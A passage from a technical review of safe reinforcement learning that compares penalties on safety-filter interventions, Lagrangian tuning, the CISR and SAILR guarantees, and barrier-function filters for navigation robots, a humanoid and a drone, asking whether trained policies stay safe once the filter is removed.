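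The quadrotor improved on both measures, probably because a balanced quadrotor is both safe and well rewarded. In the heating task, where the agent controls a heat pump and a battery, the overrides disappeared but the return got worse. With A2C on the same task, the overrides fell from 17.5 to 2.2 as w rose to 2, and the return improved from −14.1 to −13.4. The pendulum had almost no overrides to begin with, yet at w = 2 the agent's losses were four times as large.

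The navigation results are the strangest, because a heavier penalty produced more overrides. An obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best route runs along the edge of the safe region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* attributes the increase to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task in this setting. A policy that the filter constantly corrects cannot be the best one under the penalized reward, since the robot could avoid the penalty by proposing the same movements itself. The failure must therefore lie in the training. Individual runs varied widely, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

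### Preventing interventions without a penalty

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that fixed penalties are too hard to tune. They trained a shielded PPO agent in a simulated environment where a small robot must reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not affect how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance at the task suffered badly. The imaginary car changes in a similar way when the penalty rises tenfold, from relying on its shield at L = 1 to parking at L = 10.

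Their alternative changes the agent's action before the shield has to intervene. Each action lasts for several control steps, and the shield checks the robot's path at every one of them. An action can therefore pass at first and still end in an emergency stop halfway through. Thumm and colleagues added a check at the start, which simulates the whole action followed by a stop. If the path could meet an obstacle, one of two methods supplies a different action:

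- Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes within a fixed number of attempts, the robot carries out a neutral action, such as no movement.
- Proactive projection looks along the straight line toward the intended end point and aims for the farthest point that the robot can reach without a collision. If that path fails the check, the method tries a nearer point.

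The experiments compared projection and replacement with an ordinary shielded agent and a shielded agent whose penalty adjusted itself during training. They used two navigation tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, with ten training runs of 2 million steps. In all four settings, projection greatly reduced the number of interventions. It earned slightly less return than the ordinary shielded agent but more than the agent with the self-adjusting penalty. Replacement helped less because its random search often found no acceptable action.

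In another task, a robot arm with six joints had to reach a target near a moving person. The shield interrupted the ordinary agent on 2.5 percent of steps, down from as much as 7.5 percent early in training. Both proactive methods lowered this to about 0.25 percent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only a little. The self-adjusting penalty never produced an agent that did the task well with few interventions, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

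The fall to 0.25 percent counts only emergency stops, not the actions that the new check changed beforehand. The robot moves more smoothly, which is what Thumm and colleagues wanted, but the agent receives no penalty when the check replaces its proposed action, so it has no more reason than before to propose safe ones. Proactive correction adds to the layer, so it cannot replace the penalty for a designer who hopes to remove the layer.

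### Letting training set the weight

The self-adjusting penalty in that comparison comes from constrained reinforcement learning. The designer sets a target number of overrides per episode, d, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it. The usual rule, called the Lagrangian method, is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(n − d)),

where n is the average number of overrides in recent episodes and η is a step size. The weight λ, also called the multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds the target and falls while it stays below. Because each update adds to the last, λ reflects the accumulated excess over the target. Thumm and colleagues used a refined version that also responds directly to the current excess and to how fast it is changing.

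In the car example, a target of 2 overrides per trip works well. The car starts by relying on its shield, with three overrides per trip, so the penalty climbs. Once the penalty passes 2, careful driving becomes the best policy, the number of overrides falls to the target and the penalty stops moving. With a target of 1, even careful driving exceeds the target, so the penalty climbs to 9 and hovers there, with the car parked about half the time. With a target of 2.5, the penalty hovers around 2, and the car relies on its shield on about half its trips. The designer has to know how many false alarms a careful driver would set off, but no longer has to know what an override is worth in seconds.

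The step size η needs tuning as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tests the Lagrangian method with a cost that counts safety violations rather than overrides. On the larger of two maps, at one cost limit, the average return was 0.607 with a step size of 0.01, 0.405 with 0.02, 0.203 with 0.05 and zero with 0.15. Each average covers three training runs, and the figures are almost exactly what three, two, one and no successful runs would give. A larger step size seems to have made it more likely that an agent learned nothing useful.

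Several recent methods try to make the adjustment steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows a technique from control engineering that continually estimates disturbances in training and compensates for them when updating the multiplier. The paper presents this as a replacement for manual tuning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a learned multiplier to balance the task reward against imitating a person's interventions. The average multiplier rose above 1 early in training, when the policy was still far from the behaviour it was imitating, and later settled near 0.3.

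A single multiplier also penalizes an override at the edge of a staircase as heavily as one caused by a faulty sensor in an empty corridor. Some methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning a car's path, treats the multiplier as a measure of safety. It is zero where the constraint has no effect, finite at the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. If the constraint were "no overrides", the penalty would grow without limit wherever a false alarm was unavoidable, and the agent would learn to avoid a harmless place.

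Multipliers of this kind are also harder to train. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard update makes them oscillate severely when a neural network represents them. The paper proposes computing a target value for each multiplier and training the network to match it. Such multipliers may not always be worth the added difficulty. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses a single number, though it acknowledges that the multiplier should in theory vary with the state and action. That number grew large enough in training to enforce the constraint.

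*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve task performance and blocks of steps that make the policy safer, rather than adding the two objectives together. The designer has no weight to set but must decide how many safety steps to take and when. If the number of safety steps grows logarithmically, the policy satisfies the constraint in the limit, but the proof covers only the states in the training data.

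## When a policy provably stays safe without the layer

A policy behaves the same with the safety layer on or off until the first moment at which the layer would override it. If the policy fails without the layer, it either fails before that moment, as it would have done with the layer on, or it passes a point where the layer would have stepped in. Therefore

F(layer off) ≤ F(layer on) + P(override),

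where F is the probability of failure and P(override) is the probability of at least one override. A policy that fails in 1 percent of episodes with the layer on, and triggers an override in 2 percent, will fail in at most 3 percent without it. Two methods turn this inequality into a guarantee by making overrides rare. CISR limits how many the agent may cause, and SAILR penalizes them.

### CISR and the limit on rescues

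*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic teacher that protects an agent while it learns. Each of the teacher's interventions consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the agent when it enters one. Turchetta and colleagues assume the teacher can't help after training. For example, a motion-capture laboratory can keep a robot from colliding only while the robot is inside it.

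The student has to keep within two limits during training: an average of τ visits to trigger states per episode, and an average of κ′ failures per episode that the teacher doesn't prevent. Turchetta and colleagues prove that if τ + κ′ is no larger than κ, the failure rate that the designer will accept, any policy that meets both limits in training also keeps its failure rate within κ without the teacher. With κ = 0.05, for instance, the teacher could allow 0.03 trigger visits and 0.02 failures per episode. Rescues don't reduce the reward itself, but the student's algorithm enforces the limits with the Lagrangian method, which in practice penalizes the student for rescues.

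Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid on which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water, and slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. A soft reset put the student back where it had been one step earlier. Students trained only with soft resets reached the goal in 83 to 85 percent of episodes once the teacher was removed. They attribute this plateau to the resets, which let students recover from mistakes in a way that is impossible without the teacher. A hard reset, which sent the student back to the start, made exploration so difficult that no student learned to reach the goal. The best results came from a teacher that had learned, by training 30 earlier students, to begin with soft resets and then switch to hard ones. Its students succeeded in 96 percent of episodes and never fell in during training. Students trained without a teacher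 succeeded in 77 percent of episodes and fell in about 3,000 times each during training.

The second task was to land a spacecraft on rugged ground that it could not sense. The teacher caught the craft when it left a funnel-shaped region above the landing pad, and the funnel could be narrow or wide. The table gives averages for ten students under each arrangement.

| Training | Failures during training | Successful landings without teacher | Failed landings without teacher |
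|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The teacher prevented almost all crashes during training, but students trained only with the narrow funnel later crashed nearly four times as often as students that never had a teacher, because they had seen too little of the space outside the funnel. The learned sequence removed most of this difference, and when Turchetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds, its students landed about as often as the unprotected ones. About one in ten landings still failed. The proof covers only students that meet the limits, and a student may finish training without meeting them.

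### SAILR's rule for overriding

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, go further than CISR by giving a recipe for deciding when to intervene and bounding how much return the agent loses. Their method, SAILR, also works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, because the constraint enters only through the penalty.

The rule needs a backup policy μ and a risk estimate ρ(s, a). The estimate is the probability that the agent will end up in an unsafe state if it takes action a now and the backup policy acts from then on. The layer overrides an action when

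ρ(s, a) − ρ(s, μ) > η,

where ρ(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy takes over at once, and η is a threshold (not the step size of the Lagrangian method, which has the same letter). Suppose the backup policy would fail with probability 0.02 from the current state. With η = 0.01, the layer allows an action that raises the risk to 0.025 and blocks one that raises it to 0.05.

If the backup policy is useless in some state and a crash is almost certain whatever happens, a layer that blocked every action above a fixed level of risk would block everything. Under SAILR's rule, the difference in risk is close to zero in that state, so the layer lets the agent try something. The backup policy therefore needs to be safe only from the states where episodes begin, and it need not be good at the task.

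### Ending the record at the first override

When the layer intervenes, the backup policy takes the real machine to safety, but the learning algorithm never sees this. Its record of the episode stops at the override, with the proposed action and a negative reward of −λ. Wagener and colleagues call the problem defined by these shortened records a surrogate. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The learning algorithm supplies a policy.
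2. The policy runs in the real environment with the layer on.
3. The program cuts each record at the first override and enters the penalty there.
4. The algorithm updates the policy on the shortened records, and the designer may also use the new data to improve the risk estimate.

An override thus reduces the agent's return by λ plus everything it would have earned afterwards. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.8 per step loses up to 80 points of future return, which can be far more than the penalty. The agent also gains nothing when the layer rescues it skilfully, because its records leave out the reward that follows.

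This works only if the reward is never negative, and SAILR's theorem assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. An agent that loses a point for every second of a trip would score higher if the episode ended early, so a designer who uses negative rewards would first have to shift them upward.

### The theorem

The main theorem sets λ = 1 and compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*, such as the best safe one:

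V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · P(π*) + ε

F(π̂) ≤ ρ₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

Both lines describe behaviour without the layer. V is the return, and F is the probability of failure, discounted so that early failures count more. P(π*) is the similarly discounted probability that the layer would override π* at some point. The optimization error ε is how far the trained policy's return in the surrogate problem falls short of the best possible, and ρ₀ is the backup policy's estimated risk at the start of an episode.

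The remaining symbol, σ, measures how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic in a single step. It is the smallest number, zero or above, for which

ρ(s, a) + σ ≥ γ · (average of ρ(s′, μ) over the next states s′)

holds for every safe state and every action, with ρ counted as 1 when the agent has just failed. If the estimate gives an action a risk of 0.010, but the states it leads to have an average discounted risk of 0.013, then σ is at least 0.003. An exact estimate has σ = 0, and so does one that is consistently pessimistic. Small errors can accumulate, so the backup policy's true risk may exceed the estimate by up to σ/(1 − γ).

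With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and the highest possible return is also 100. If the layer would override the best policy with probability 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of those 100 points, plus ε, though an intermediate line of the proof gives 1.01 instead of 2. The safety bound is much more sensitive, since a combined σ + η of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted probability of failure. To keep σ that small with an otherwise exact estimate, the designer would need an error of no more than about 0.0005 for every action in every state.

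The layer allows only actions that add at most η to the estimated risk, and the estimate may be too low by up to σ, so each step adds at most σ + η to the true risk. Over a discounted episode, these additions total at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ), which bounds the failures with the layer on. By the inequality at the start of this section, adding the probability of an override bounds the failures without it.

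The last part shows that a nearly optimal policy seldom causes an override. If a policy sometimes proposes blocked actions, replacing each of them with an allowed action gives a new policy that gets at least as much reward and incurs no penalties. So if the original policy is within ε of the best, its expected penalties can't exceed ε. With λ = 1, its probability of being overridden can't exceed ε either.

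The best policy in the surrogate problem therefore never triggers the layer, so it obeys even the layer's unnecessary limits. The theorem accounts for this through P(π*). If false alarms would interrupt the best policy with probability 0.5, the bound on lost return is 100, which guarantees nothing. Wagener and colleagues identify the least restrictive of the safest rules, which takes its risk estimate from the safest possible policy and sets η to zero. If some policy can do the task with no risk, this rule never overrides it, but computing the rule exactly requires solving the safety problem in advance.

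### A heavier penalty

For a general penalty λ, the two bounds become

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (λ + 1/(1 − γ)) · P(π*) + ε

F(π̂) ≤ F(π̂ with the layer on) + ε/λ.

The error ε appears in both lines but matters much more in the second, because returns run up to 100 while a probability can't exceed 1. With λ = 1, an error of one point adds 1 to the bound on failure, which then excludes nothing, even though a training run that close to the best return looks like a success. The table shows the effect of the penalty when ε stays at 1, γ is 0.99 and the layer would override the best policy with probability 0.01.

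| Penalty λ | Added to the failure bound | Return lost to overrides, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 |

These figures favor a very large penalty, since it barely reduces return, but they hold only if ε stays at 1, which is unlikely. Early in training the agent triggers the layer often, and subtracting 100 points for each override makes returns vary so much between episodes that the algorithm can't easily identify which actions were good. Wagener and colleagues warn of this variance. If ε grows in proportion to λ, the safety bound doesn't improve at all.

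They also tried several penalties on a simulated running robot. Larger penalties made the agent safe earlier in training and made the trained policy safer without the layer, but lowered its return. Evidently, none of the penalties they tested was large enough to ruin the learning altogether.

### Every blocked action needs an alternative

The last part of the proof replaces each blocked action with an allowed one, so it fails if the agent reaches a state where the layer blocks every action. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions "partial" if every state with a blocked action also has an allowed one. Their rule satisfies this condition when η is at least zero. The action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup policy's choice, so the layer never blocks it.

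That argument depends on the backup policy choosing from the same actions as the agent. If the layer is an external kill switch, or a teacher who can catch a falling bicycle, the agent may be unable to take the safest action, and the designer has to show separately that the condition holds. The car with unavoidable false alarms violated the condition because its shield intervened twice no matter what the car did.

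An appendix to the SAILR paper gives a small counterexample. From state 1 the agent can move to state 2, which earns a reward of 1, or to state 3, which is safe and earns nothing. In state 2 the only action leads to disaster, so the layer overrides it and applies a penalty of λ. The route through state 2 has a return of 1 − γλ, and the safe route has a return of 0. With γ = 0.99 and the theorem's penalty of 1, the dangerous route returns 0.01 more. The best policy in training therefore always takes the dangerous route and depends on the layer's override, so it always ends in disaster when the layer is removed.

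A penalty of 2 would correct this case, because the dangerous route would then be worth −0.98. But no single penalty is large enough for every problem of this kind, because the override can come later. If it comes T steps after the reward, the route is worth 1 − γᵀλ, which is positive at λ = 2 once T reaches 69, and at λ = 100 once T reaches 459.

### The point robot and the half-cheetah

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, using PPO to train the agent. The first robot was a point that earned reward for moving fast along a circle of radius 5 but had to stay in a strip reaching 2.5 units to either side of the centre. The backup policy braked to a stop. They estimated risk in three ways: with neural networks, with an accurate model of the robot, and with a model that gave it half its true mass. To make the layer more cautious, they counted states near the edge of the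 strip as partly unsafe.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention" compares SAILR with three constrained methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy update within the constraint. Primal-dual optimization (PDO) is the Lagrangian method. CSC adds a learned risk estimate to PDO to filter out unsafe actions. Over ten random seeds, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns and were safer without the layer than all three competitors, and they had fewer violations during training.

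The extra caution mattered. When only actual violations counted as unsafe, the version with the accurate model was the only one that both trained safely and earned a high return afterwards. With the wrong mass, violations accumulated during training, and the final policy was less safe and earned a lower return. This agrees with the theorem, in which errors in the risk estimate raise σ.

The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. Two versions of SAILR used a controller that planned 16 steps ahead, one with an accurate model and the other with a biased model. A third used a heuristic that predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if it would fall outside 0.4 to 0.9. All three earned returns comparable to CPO's, with orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained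 methods.

The heuristic version had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the layer. The policies trained with the planning controller were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the heuristic likely broke the condition about alternatives. When a falling robot is one step from the limit, every available action may take it past that limit. They had narrowed the permitted range to leave some room for recovery, but only at the top. In a further experiment that supports their explanation, any penalty above zero was enough to produce a safe policy with the planning controller, whereas the heuristic needed a fairly large one.

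No failures occurred with the layer active, so the failures without it almost certainly began where it would have intervened. The policy still relied on the layer to correct it despite the penalty, and the clean training record did not show this.

The policies in the successful runs were much safer than the theorem guarantees, but the runs don't confirm its numbers because the thresholds were far too high for the bound to be useful. The neural-network version used η = 0.08 and the planning controller used η = 0.2. With γ = 0.99, these values add 8 and 20 to the theorem's stated bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1. A tighter formula inside the proof gives 0.89 and 0.95, even with a perfect backup policy and no other error.

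### How large a penalty on failure has to be

Most other theorems in this area concern a penalty on failures. They are relevant to intervention penalties because a designer can treat an override as a failure that ends the episode, as SAILR does. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy safe, and that any larger penalty preserves optimality. This is compatible with the SAILR counterexample, in which each path length has a large enough penalty but no single penalty works for all lengths. The paper adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

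Its size depends on how long an agent can go on collecting reward after a fatal mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within at most H steps, after which the agent loses C at every step forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can collect at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) before the losses begin, and a safe agent earns at least 0. Safe actions are therefore always better if

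C > (1 − γᴴ)/γᴴ.

With γ = 0.99, this requires a C of about 0.11 when disaster follows within 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a related result for a penalty computed from a learned risk estimate. That result also requires a limit on the delay before disaster, and assumptions about how the policy behaves in safe states. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that the smallest penalty that minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state depends on the size of the problem.

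A more recent theorem includes the cost of supervision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) considers an agent that can ask for help and an overseer who can step in, at costs c₁ and c₂ per step. It proves that every optimal pair of policies is safe if the penalty for a violation exceeds

(c₁ + c₂)/((1 − γ)p),

where p is a lower limit on the probability that an unsafe pair of policies will actually cause a violation. Among the safe pairs, the optimal one also spends the least on oversight. With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 2,000 if p is 0.01, and 200,000 if p is 0.0001. A policy that errs once in a million episodes would make the requirement larger still. The result also covers the agent and overseer together, so it does not imply that the agent would be safe alone.

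### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems for SAILR and CISR hold only if the environment stays the same after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) shows that a small change can make a safe policy unsafe. A policy that learned to balance a pole on a cart was perfectly safe without a shield in the original task. When the task lasted longer, it almost never stayed safe to the end, although its reward was still good. Moving from simulation to a real robot changes much more than episode length, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the gap between the two as one reason a robot without a shield may violate its constraints.

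SAILR's theorem discounts later failures, which is a problem for long tasks even in an unchanged environment. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts as 0.0066 of a failure. A robot that was certain to crash at that step would still satisfy the limit of 0.01 that Wagener and colleagues set for the constrained methods in their experiments. A designer can raise γ to reduce the discounting, but this also raises the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the failure bound. At γ = 0.999, the same σ + η of 0.001 adds 1 to the bound instead of 0.1.

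The designer also can't measure two of the quantities in the bound. The optimization error ε depends on the best possible return, which is unknown in practice, and PPO isn't guaranteed to get close to it. The slack σ is a worst case over all states and actions, but testing a neural network covers only a sample of them. A camera-based detector, or a human supervisor who reacts to whatever looks alarming, has no risk estimate for which σ could be calculated.

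The inequality at the start of this section does not require either quantity. A designer can run the finished policy with the layer on and count the episodes that contain an override. If none of 300 independent episodes contains one, the true rate is below 1 percent with about 95 percent confidence, and removing the layer adds no more than that to the probability of failure under the same conditions. The count does not cover dangers that the detector misses, which have to be accounted for in the other term, F(layer on). For the half-cheetah with the heuristic rule, this test would almost certainly have exposed the problem before anyone switched the layer off.

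## Robots trained with a filter and run without one

SAILR needs a risk estimate for every action, and small errors in the estimate can make its guarantee worthless. Control engineers often use a formula for the robot's distance from danger instead, and limit how fast that distance may shrink. A filter built on such a formula can take little enough computation to correct thousands of simulated robots at once. The method CBF-RL uses one to train a humanoid robot, which then walks without the filter.

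### The barrier rule

The warehouse robot's filter used a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The filter let h decrease at a rate of at most αh.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and α is 2 per second. The distance may then shrink by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.5, the filter cuts the speed to 1.0, and the designer can charge the agent for the correction of 0.5. A robot that always moves at the limit follows the curve

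h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt),

so it is 6.8 centimetres from the wall after one second and 0.9 centimetres after two, but it never arrives.

In two or more dimensions, the filter uses the gradient ∇h, which points in the direction in which h grows fastest. The robot's velocity v must satisfy

∇h · v ≥ −αh.

The filter restricts only the part of the motion that leads toward the obstacle. If a robot half a metre from a pillar proposes to move toward it at 1.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.8, the filter reduces the speed toward the pillar to 1.0 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

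A function counts as a control barrier function only if the robot can always find an action that obeys the rule. Distance alone fails this test for a car that needs two seconds to brake, so its barrier must also include speed.

### The filter and the safety reward in CBF-RL

CBF-RL applies both the filter and a penalty during training, which takes place entirely in simulation. At each step, the policy proposes a velocity v. If v breaks the barrier rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that obeys it:

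v_safe = v + (−αh − ∇h · v) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

The simulator moves the robot at this safe velocity, and PPO updates the policy using the task reward plus a safety reward for the proposal.

Finding the nearest allowed velocity usually requires solving an optimization problem at every step. With a single constraint, the formula above gives the exact answer directly, which saves computing time when 4,096 simulated robots train in parallel. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends CBF-RL training to several constraints with a faster way of computing the filter. Its experiment measured computing time but did not test how safely the policy behaved without the filter.

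Yang and colleagues define the safety reward as

w · [min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1],

where w is a weight and σ sets how quickly the second part grows with the correction. The table applies it to the robot half a metre from the wall, with σ = 0.5 and before multiplying by w.

| Proposed speed (m/s) | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
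| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.63 | −1.13 |
| 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

The second part behaves like a squared penalty when corrections are small, and it never falls below −1. The first part is proportional to the excess speed, so training still clearly rewards improvement when the agent's proposed speed is only slightly too high.

Yang and colleagues set the weight w to 100 in their navigation task, so proposing 1.5 metres per second at this distance would lower the reward by about 113 points. A collision lowers it by 1 point, and a step at full speed straight toward the goal raises it by 20. The safety reward therefore outweighs the other terms whenever the robot's proposals are far outside the limit.

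### The theorem covers the filtered robot

The barrier rule describes continuous motion, but a simulator moves the robot in steps of length Δt and holds its velocity constant during each one. Yang and colleagues prove that the rule survives this change almost intact. For a robot that can take on any velocity at once and a smooth h, the value after k steps satisfies

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h_0 − μ/(αΔt),

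as long as the robot stays within a bounded region. Here μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as a straight line over one step. For the flat wall μ is zero, and with α = 2 and steps of 0.005 seconds, each step leaves at least 99 percent of the remaining distance. For a curved barrier, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter.

This theorem applies to velocities that obey the barrier rule, which are the ones the filter outputs. It doesn't limit the velocities the policy proposes, so it guarantees nothing once the filter is removed. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* makes the same point about filters in general. The navigation task also doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Its h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which isn't smooth where two are equally near, and a correction away from one can send the robot toward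 the other.

A guarantee for the unfiltered policy would require a limit on its errors. Suppose the policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν. Each step then satisfies

h_{k+1} ≥ (1 − αΔt)h_k − νΔt,

and h can never fall below −ν/α. With α = 2 and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot could go at most 5 centimetres past the edge, and the designer could move the edge back by that much.

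Gadipudi and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for teams of robots that follow velocity commands. Their policy learns to imitate the filter's output, and the bound depends on how closely it matches that output. To extend the bound from the training data to deployment, they must assume that the policy does not visit any region far more often than the data cover it. Yang and colleagues offer no such bound for CBF-RL, so the evidence for removing its filter is experimental.

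### Navigation with and without the filter

In the first experiments, a disc-shaped robot had to reach a goal in a simulated square room with round obstacles. Yang and colleagues randomized the positions of the robot, the goal and the obstacles. They trained one policy with both the filter and the safety reward, one with only the filter, one with only the safety reward and one with neither, then tested them in 1,000 random rooms. The table gives the share of successful runs.

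| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the two policies trained with it performed almost equally well, so an observer could not have told which one depended on it. Without the filter, the policy that had never been penalized for corrections failed more often than the policy with no safety training. Like the snakes trained with a shield but no feedback, it had not learned from penalties or crashes.

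The safety reward accounts for nearly all the improvement in this test. Training with both the reward and the filter, rather than the reward alone, raised the success rate in runs without a filter by 0.8 percentage points, or eight runs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

Training with the filter also seemed to help when Yang and colleagues randomly disturbed the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed. Without a filter at run time, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the safety reward alone. These rates have no margin of error for differences between training runs, so the four-point gap is suggestive at best.

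Even the best unfiltered policy failed in 73 of 1,000 rooms, compared with 10 when its filter was on. By the inequality from the previous section, the filter must have intervened in at least 6.3 percent of its runs. The policy had learned most of the constraint but still needed occasional corrections, some of which prevented failures.

The comparison with the untreated policies may also overstate the benefit of the safety reward. Those policies directly lost only 1 point for a collision, a twentieth of what they could earn in a single step at full speed. A heavier penalty might have taught them to avoid obstacles without any barrier.

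### A humanoid among obstacles and on stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Each policy sets target positions for 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. Since it would be hard to write a barrier for every joint, they based the barriers on simpler quantities. For obstacles, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders, and the filter acted on the robot's horizontal velocity. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, to keep the robot from hitting the stair with its toe.

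The policies trained in simulation ran on the real robot without further training or a filter. In the obstacle trial, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them, even when its operator's velocity command would have caused a collision. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with 14-centimetre risers, sensing only its own joints and movement.

Indoors, the G1 also went up and down stairs with 30-centimetre risers. The robot caught its feet on the same stairs and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without the barrier. Outdoors, the G1 climbed two kinds of concrete stairs with risers of 14 and 15 centimetres.

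The paper doesn't report the number of trials or the success rate for any of these tests, so they show that the robot can do the tasks without a filter, but not how often it fails. No hardware run had the filter on for comparison. Training for the stair policy also included a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty for force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not be the only reason the robot could handle the high stairs.

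### A drone that depends on its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested how the penalty's weight affects a policy before and after they removed its filter. Their simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, so a perfect flight would score 250. The filter made sure that a safe route remained over the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

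They compared three changes to training, alone and in combination: filtering the actions, penalizing the squared correction, and starting each episode in a state that the filter could certify as safe. The penalty made flight smoother and reduced violations during training, but only filtering brought violations close to zero. Safe starting states made learning much faster. Combining all three gave the best return with the filter on, but each training step took about five times as long to compute as in ordinary training.

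The next table compares the complete method at four penalty weights with two policies trained without a filter. The returns exclude all penalties and are averaged over five training runs, each tested from 100 starting points.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
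| Complete method, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Complete method, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Complete method, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Complete method, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of 1 worked best with the filter on, but removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2, which means the drone spent most of the flight far from its path. With a weight of 10, the return was only 3.4 points lower with the filter on, and removing the filter did not reduce the average. However, the results varied much more after removal, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14.

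All the drone's policies violated constraints once the filter was off, even those that earned a good return, though heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even when training penalizes corrections.

Their results are compatible with those of CBF-RL, where the heavily penalized policy also kept most of its performance but lost some safety. A designer can't transfer penalty weights between the two methods, because one penalizes velocities and the other rotor thrusts.

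In real-world tests, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small Crazyflie drone five times with each of five policies. The complete method with a weight of 1 again had the best return, 316.1 out of 375. A policy trained without a filter or a penalty scored 263.5, and one trained with a penalty of 1 per violation scored 311.7. These flights tested how well the policy and filter worked together, so they don't show how the policies would perform with the filter removed.

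### Fewer corrections during training

A filter's corrections can become smaller during training even when the agent isn't penalized for them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift around bends while a filter adjusted its planned curve. The filter changed the plan heavily in an early training episode and much less in a late one. The task reward favoured staying near the middle of the track, so the agent had a reason to propose curves similar to the filter's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could omit the filter after enough training to save time, but they didn't test the car without it.

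The filter-only policy in the navigation task is a reason for caution. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) gives another example of a policy relying on its filter. In that paper, partly trained drone policies kept learning as they flew through two unfamiliar mazes. About two thirds of the filtered policy's proposals broke the constraint, but every acceleration the drone carried out obeyed it. Not all of those proposals would have caused a crash, because the constraint is stricter than necessary to avoid the walls.

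### Later humanoids with barrier penalties

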